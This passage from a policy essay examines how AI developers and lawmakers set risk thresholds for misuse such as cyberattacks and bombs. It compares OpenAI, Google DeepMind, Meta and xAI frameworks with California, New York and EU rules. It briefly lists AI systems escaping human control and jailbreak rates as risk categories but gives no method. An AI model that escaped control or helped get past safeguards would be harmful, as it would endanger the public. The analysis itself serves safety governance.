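Critics can object that these calculations only make opinions look scientific. No data connect a score on a hacking test with the number of ransomware attacks, so the link comes only from the experts' estimates. Murray and colleagues concede this but reply that the alternatives are worse or impossible, since nobody can run a controlled trial in which state spies attack real targets with and without AI. Experts can also consider models that don't exist yet, which a trial can't measure.

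Their point that nuclear engineers also rely on expert judgement supports their case less than it seems to. Engineers use judgement mainly to fill gaps between parts they can test separately, while in the cyber study every estimate of what AI changes comes from expert judgement.

The experts in the study made visible mistakes. One gave a figure for the effect of AI that was a third of the baseline they had been told to start from. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The researchers had each expert work alone, then discuss the estimates with the group and revise them, which should catch some such errors. They also averaged over several experts to reduce the effect of individual bias, but averaging doesn't remove a bias the experts share. Active Site's trial suggests this can happen, since virologists greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed.

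Murray and colleagues tested whether an expert would notice errors in a baseline. They falsified three of 12 probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, and asked a cybersecurity specialist to review all 12. He objected to all three false ones. This is encouraging, but the test involved one person and only baseline figures, with which specialists have experience. It doesn't show that anyone would notice a false estimate of what a future model will do.

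The experts estimate averages, and people find it hard to allow for an event that is very unlikely but thousands of times worse than usual. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates total risk where such events matter, and recommend modelling them separately. They also assume that the number of attackers is unrelated to the chance of success, although more people would probably try if success became more likely.

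Proponents' best argument for using numbers is that numbers can turn out to be wrong. A phrase like "a significant increase in risk" is compatible with almost any outcome. If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage and losses stay flat, analysts know to revise it. Specific figures also let two experts find out whether they disagree about, for example, the number of attackers or the damage per attack.

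This works for a tenfold increase but not for small ones. Anterola and colleagues calculated a rise of $67.9 billion, about 14% of a baseline whose true value could be a fifth as large or twice as large. If analysts measured cybercrime the same way every year, they might detect a rise of that size, but they couldn't easily tell whether AI had caused it. For biological weapons, decades could pass without any evidence for or against the estimate.

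Home-made bombs fall between the two. ATF's counts would give a developer a baseline for one country, but they vary too much for the developer to detect an error of a few per cent. The developer would still need experts to estimate how many attempts fail, how many more people would try if they had the model, and how much a model with a given test score would improve their chances.

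## Thresholds in company policies and in law

Companies and legislators have set limits without waiting for better estimates of harm. A testable limit would have to specify a harm, a probability, a baseline and a test. Most current limits specify a harm and some specify a baseline, but none of those discussed below specifies a numerical probability.

Home-made bombs fall outside almost all of these thresholds. Those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta mainly concern unconventional weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control or speed up AI research. OpenAI has no formal threshold even for nuclear weapons, which it lists as an area for further research. The companies deal with ordinary explosives through their general safety rules. A developer that claims its model doesn't increase the risk of a home-made bomb therefore can't cite one of these thresholds as evidence.

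### What the companies have written

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework sets two capability thresholds for each danger. In OpenAI's summary, a model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a model at the Critical level could open up new ones.

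For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. It reaches the Critical threshold if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. The High threshold specifies an actor, a task and a baseline, but it doesn't quantify "meaningful". OpenAI also describes the risk as a "significantly increased" likelihood of attacks without estimating that likelihood.

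The most precise threshold in the framework concerns the speed of research. A model is Critical if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Evaluators who agreed on what counts as a generation could check this by comparing dates. However, faster research has a much less direct link to deaths than help with a weapon does.

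OpenAI first applied a Critical threshold in 2026. For cyberattacks, one way for a model to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, an upcoming model. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the level.

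The framework commits OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that in August OpenAI had paused many research tasks related to Astra until they could meet a stricter security standard. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. So a threshold without a probability can still lead a company to delay research and use more computing power. But readers can't tell from the threshold how much harm OpenAI expected from Astra, or how much of it the safeguards would prevent. OpenAI has since been rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023.

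Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to the expected-harm formula. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes the company's threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, resulting in "additional expected harm at severe scale". "Additional" implies a baseline and "expected" a probability, but the phrase gives no figure for either.

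The term "severe scale" is also ambiguous. Suppose a model raised the yearly chance of an event that would kill 10,000 people from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, which would add two expected deaths a year. The model crosses the threshold if "severe scale" describes the event, but might not if it describes the added expected harm.

Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind accepts the risk of any model that stays below every threshold, reasoning that such a model shouldn't be able to contribute substantially to serious harm. In April 2026 it added a lower set of thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for some less extreme risks. A model that crosses a misuse threshold needs safeguards that bring the remaining risk to "an acceptable level", which the company decides case by case.

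Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and identifies scenarios that could lead to them. Its first framework set the threshold at models that would "uniquely enable" such a scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that particular model. If two companies had equally capable models, neither model would have met this threshold, because an attacker could have used the other. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026, instead covers models that would "substantially contribute" to a scenario. A model can now meet the threshold even if an equally capable one exists, but evaluators can still disagree about what counts as a substantial contribution.

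Meta usually tests a model without its safeguards, and the company's Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk then assign the risk level. A second assessment covers the model with its safeguards. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), for example, concluded that safeguards had reduced catastrophic risks to "acceptable levels" for release in the company's Meta AI service.

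### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack by an AI system without meaningful human oversight. An attack using a conventional bomb that a person built with a chatbot's help would not qualify, regardless of the number of deaths.

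The Act sets a baseline by excluding information that people could find in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model, but it doesn't specify a probability. If a model could contribute to an incident that kills 60 people, the expected harm is six deaths a year at an annual probability of one in ten, and 0.00006 at one in a million. The word "material" presumably excludes the second case, but the Act doesn't specify a cutoff between the two.

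New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators first set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, then amended it to match California's limits of 50 people and $1 billion. Company thresholds differ much more. xAI has used more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI's figure is in the thousands of people. An attack that killed 200 people would therefore be catastrophic under Californian law but well below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit the Californian Act and the European rules.

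SB 53 requires large developers to publish their own frameworks, including the thresholds they use, and to comply with them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) notes that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to be vague. If a developer promised that jailbreaks would succeed less than 1% of the time, an outside test could show that it had broken its promise, which would be much harder to show if it had only promised "robust" safeguards. The fine is also small for a company with billions in revenue, so bad publicity may be the greater deterrent.

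The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. That threshold determines which developers have extra duties, not how much risk they may create. Developers can show that they meet those duties by signing the EU's Code of Practice. For each systemic risk, the Code requires them to define measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Adding risk estimates is optional. Developers must also explain how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must leave a safety margin and may not proceed if the risk is unacceptable.

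The Code therefore requires a test but lets the developer choose the passing score. METR (2025) published a sample framework based mainly on the Code, with a section on risk tiers, and warned that it did not believe the sample "reduces risks to acceptable levels". A company could presumably copy much of the required structure and still set limits that are far too loose. The European Commission could reject such limits, but it would then have to decide for itself how much risk is acceptable.

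| Threshold | Harm | Probability | Baseline | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High level for biology | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No number | Tools of 2021 | Company's choice |
| Google DeepMind, manipulation | "Severe scale" | No number | Implied by "additional" | Company's choice |
| Meta | Catastrophic outcomes, by type | No number | Comparable models, for context | Company's choice |
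| California | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | No number | Sources other than AI models | Company's choice |
| EU Code | Systemic risks, by type | Optional | Company's choice | Measurable tiers that the company defines |

Authorities have had little time to enforce the legal duties, so it is still unclear how strict they are. California's Act has applied for less than a year, New York's has not yet taken effect, and the European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models only in August 2026.

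### How the policies scored in December 2025

Stelling and colleagues assessed the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Meta scored highest on defining how much risk it would tolerate, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. The other nine companies scored below 10%.

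The companies did better at describing harms than at stating what probability of harm they would accept. Meta scored 75% for describing the outcomes it wanted to prevent, but no company expressed its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability or set a measurable limit for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. A policy that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would score 51%, so the companies could improve a good deal by copying each other.

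Companies can also withdraw a numerical threshold after publishing it. xAI's draft policy included specific capability thresholds, and its model Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final policy, published in August, no longer contained them. The assessment doesn't establish why xAI removed them. Outsiders could see the change because the draft was public, but they could not have seen it if xAI had only promised to avoid "severe" risk.

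The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a company could score well with a precise threshold that is far too high, or score badly despite careful internal work. The criteria are deliberately ambitious. The assessors work for SaferAI, which develops quantitative risk models and helped write the policy of G42, which came third. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have since revised their policies. But readers can easily check the main finding without the scoring system by searching a policy for a probability, and the newer wording quoted above doesn't contain one.

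### One model, four baselines

OpenAI's biological threshold uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, while Anthropic's 2025 trial used those available in 2023. The difference matters because ChatGPT came out in between. A developer could also use a world without generative AI as its baseline, or the other models already on the market.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 novices a year try to build a bomb, each success kills two people, and a new model gives novices a 4% chance of success. The expected harm with the model is eight deaths a year. The developer has promised that the model will add no more than five deaths a year.

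| Baseline | Chance of success at the baseline | Expected deaths at the baseline | Deaths added by the model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No generative AI | 0.5% | 1 | 7 | Fails |
| Tools of 2021 | 1% | 2 | 6 | Fails |
| Tools of 2023 | 2% | 4 | 4 | Passes |
| Other current models | 3.5% | 7 | 1 | Passes |

The model and the number of deaths are the same in every row. A developer that used OpenAI's baseline year would have to hold the model back or strengthen its safeguards, while one that used Anthropic's could release it as it is.

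The first row gives the total effect of generative AI on this kind of bombing, most of which this developer could not undo on its own. The last row gives the effect of the release decision. If novices can already use other current models, withholding this one would save one life a year. A government needs a fixed baseline to tell whether the situation is getting worse, and a company deciding whether to release a model also needs a baseline that includes other current models, so there is no good reason to publish only one of the two figures.

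A fixed baseline becomes harder to use as it ages. An evaluator can block chatbots in a trial but can't restore the search engines and websites of 2021 or recruit volunteers who have learned nothing from AI since. After a few years, every leading model may also exceed the limit, as already happened with Anthropic's virology threshold.

A moving baseline never becomes obsolete, but it lets small increases add up. In the example, the models already on the market lead to seven deaths a year. If ten companies in turn each released a model that added one death a year compared with the best model before it, all ten would pass easily, and the total would rise to 17.

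### Comparisons with competitors' models

Several companies have reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model with weaker safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of 13 published policies referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The six were those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

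Google DeepMind's current policy still takes such comparisons into account, on the grounds that releasing a model probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. OpenAI sets more conditions for relaxing its safeguards. It must rigorously confirm that the other model is dangerous and lacks comparable safeguards, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it. It must also stay more protective than the competitor and share information to support that claim.

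The argument for these clauses is serious. If attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, a company that keeps strict safeguards inconveniences biologists and chemists, spends money and saves hardly anyone. It may also lose customers to a competitor with weaker safeguards, and more people would then use the less safe model.

Williams and colleagues object that this works only under conditions that often don't hold. Attackers must know about the competitor's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. In a hypothetical example, 60 of 100 would-be bombers a year know about a competitor's poorly protected model, which gives them a 4% chance of success. The other 40 have a 1% chance, so an average of 2.8 attempts succeed each year. If a better-known company then weakens its safeguards to match, 90 of the 100 might have a model's help, and the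 average would rise to 3.7. If each successful attack kills two people, the second company adds 1.8 deaths a year, even though its model is no more capable than the one already available.

The argument is even weaker for accidents, because the harm grows with the number of people exposed. Users of a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice are no safer because a competitor's chatbot does the same. The same is true of AI systems that might escape human control. Williams and colleagues point out that if one such model has a 1% chance of causing disaster, a second could double that chance.

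A company also has to judge a competitor's model from the outside. It may not know which safeguards the competitor uses, since companies keep some of them secret, and it has a commercial interest in concluding that they are weak. Companies have trouble measuring even their own models. Anthropic was not certain whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold, even after a trial with human participants.

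Even if every comparison were accurate, the least careful developer could set the standard for everyone. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its competitor would stop two companies with the same clause from repeatedly undercutting each other, but both could still drop to just above the level of a third company that has hardly any safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of "risk creep" and suggested that companies might benefit from a common approach.

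Other industries rarely accept this kind of reasoning. Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. They also compare AI companies with the owners of five asbestos mines where the same man worked, when exposure in any two was enough to cause his cancer. Each owner could truthfully say that the man would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would hold all of them liable. An AI company could similarly be liable for a death even if its model added no marginal risk.

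According to Williams and colleagues, the EU Code seems to let companies compare their models with openly published ones when deciding how well to protect model weights from theft. This makes sense, because a thief gains little by stealing a model if he can download a comparable one. It is less clear whether the Code allows the same comparison for safeguards against misuse.

I would use the comparison with competitors to inform the release decision, but not to justify relaxing a limit. In the example with four baselines, a regulator could require every developer to report both the one death its own model adds and the total of eight, and could act on the total.

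### Setting capability thresholds from risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues advise deriving capability thresholds from a limit on risk. This would supply the missing probability, because a company would first have to decide what probability of harm it is willing to accept.

In the example with 100 attempts a year and two deaths per success, a limit of five added deaths allows the chance of success to rise by 2.5 percentage points. The company would set its threshold somewhat below the test score at which experts expect such a rise. If attempts later doubled, the allowed rise would halve and the company would have to lower the threshold. If the threshold were instead a phrase such as "meaningful assistance", nobody would know whether the doubling required a change.

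Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in starting from a limit on risk. A company that sets the limit in advance can't decide after a bad test result that the risk is acceptable. It can use the same unit, such as expected deaths, for weapons and cyberattacks, and so avoid spending heavily on one danger while neglecting a larger one. It can also replace a safeguard with a better one, as long as the risk stays below the limit.

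They also acknowledge that a strict risk limit has a serious drawback, because it gives a company an incentive to produce low estimates. Estimates in this field are so uncertain that a company could often halve its result by choosing different experts. Partly for this reason, they recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. This is sensible for now, but it weakens the first advantage, since a company that treats its limit as one consideration among many can still find reasons to exceed it.

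Using two limits would make the uncertainty easier to handle. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, many industries require operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of a further reduction is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An AI developer could set hypothetical limits of 50 expected deaths a year and half a death a year. If it estimated five, the true figure would still lie between the limits even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of nine in either direction. The developer would have to keep adding reasonable safeguards but would not have to defend the exact figure.

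### Who may decide what risk is acceptable

AI companies currently decide how much risk to accept. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can approve a release. Stelling and colleagues found that almost no company had committed to seeking outside guidance or public input on how much risk to accept.

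Leaving the decision with companies has practical advantages. They know their models best and can revise a threshold within weeks, while a legislature might take years. A number written into law today could also be badly wrong, as the NRC's one-in-a-million guideline for large releases turned out to be. Google DeepMind describes its decisions as a balance between safety and innovation, and a company probably knows better than a regulator what its customers would lose if it restricted a model.

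Deciding how many deaths are acceptable takes value judgements as well as knowledge of the model. Koessler and colleagues identify three behind any such limit: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to spend on reducing risk, and how cautious to be when estimates are uncertain. The people who would die in an attack mostly have no say when a company makes these judgements, even though they bear much of the risk of a release that earns the company revenue. Koessler and colleagues therefore consider regulators the most legitimate actors to set risk thresholds. They mention public consultation, which the NRC used for its safety goals, as one way to involve the people affected.

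At a summit in Seoul in 2024, governments announced that they intended to identify thresholds for severe risk, and 16 companies promised to publish their own. California and New York have since set figures for deaths and damage, but a risk threshold also needs a limit on probability. That limit is harder to set because legislators would have to say publicly what probability of an attack that kills more than 50 people they would accept, and any answer above zero would be unpopular. They would also need an agency that could check a developer's estimate against the limit. The agency could start with cyberattacks, for which there is some loss data to compare with the estimates.
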